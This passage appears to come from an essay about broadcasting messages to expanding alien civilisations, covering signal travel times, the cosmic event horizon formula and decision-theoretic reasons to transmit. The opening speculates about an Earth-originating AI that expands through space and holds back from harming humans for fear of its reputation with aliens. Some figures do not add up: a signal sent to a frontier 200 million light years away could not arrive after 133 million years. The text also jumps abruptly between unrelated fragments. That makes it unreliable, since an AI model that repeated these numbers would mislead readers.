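A reputation can also last if the recipients keep their records. Suppose a grabby civilisation's frontier is 200 million light years away, and that civilisation and an AI from Earth each expand towards the other at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, they would meet in 200 million years. A message sent today would reach the frontier after 133 million years, giving the aliens 67 million years to decide how to treat the AI. To read one bit a second from an Arecibo-class radar, they would need a dish about one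 and a half times as wide as Earth, pointed at the right spot.

The AI's restraint is the only one of these benefits that could begin at once, because it depends on what the AI expects. The AI would have to be extremely patient. Even if it valued each year just one part in a billion less than the year before, a loss in two billion years would matter only 14% as much as a loss today. An AI that found the grabby aliens model convincing would expect such a meeting whether or not anyone had transmitted.

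People might also want human knowledge or values to outlast humanity. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* examines the hypothesis that other civilisations will eventually use most of the resources humans could have used. If so, a message that influenced those civilisations could do some good even after our extinction. The message would matter less if their values were already similar to ours.

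### The cosmic event horizon

Some places will never receive anything we send. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so a signal sent today can't catch up with the most distant galaxies. The boundary of what it can reach is called the cosmic event horizon. In his 2026 paper, Kipping gives the distance that something travelling at speed u can cover, measured on a map of the universe as it is today, as

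χ = ∫ u dt / a(t),

where a(t) is the size of the universe at time t relative to its size now. For a radio signal, u is the speed of light. Because a(t) will eventually grow exponentially, each billion years of travel adds less than the one before. From now to the infinite future, the total comes to between 16 and 17 billion light years. A signal would need about 40 billion years to cover the first 90% of that.

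The signal and the reply must both fit into the same total, so we can get an answer only from within about 8 billion light years. If help came in ships at half the speed of light, the return trip would use twice as much of the total as the signal did, and the limit would be about 5.5 billion light years.

About 5% of the observable universe lies inside the event horizon. By Hanson and colleagues' figures, that region will eventually contain about 1,300 to 380,000 grabby civilisations. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect. If he is right, a broadcast can influence only those on Earth who know about it.

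A follower of CDT has nothing to gain or lose by transmitting to civilisations beyond the horizon. Supporters of ECL would still count those civilisations, which in an infinite universe vastly outnumber the ones within it. A civilisation 20 billion light years away may one day see the Milky Way as it was about three billion years ago. But it will never receive light that left after humans evolved, so it could take us into account only by working out that beings like us probably exist.
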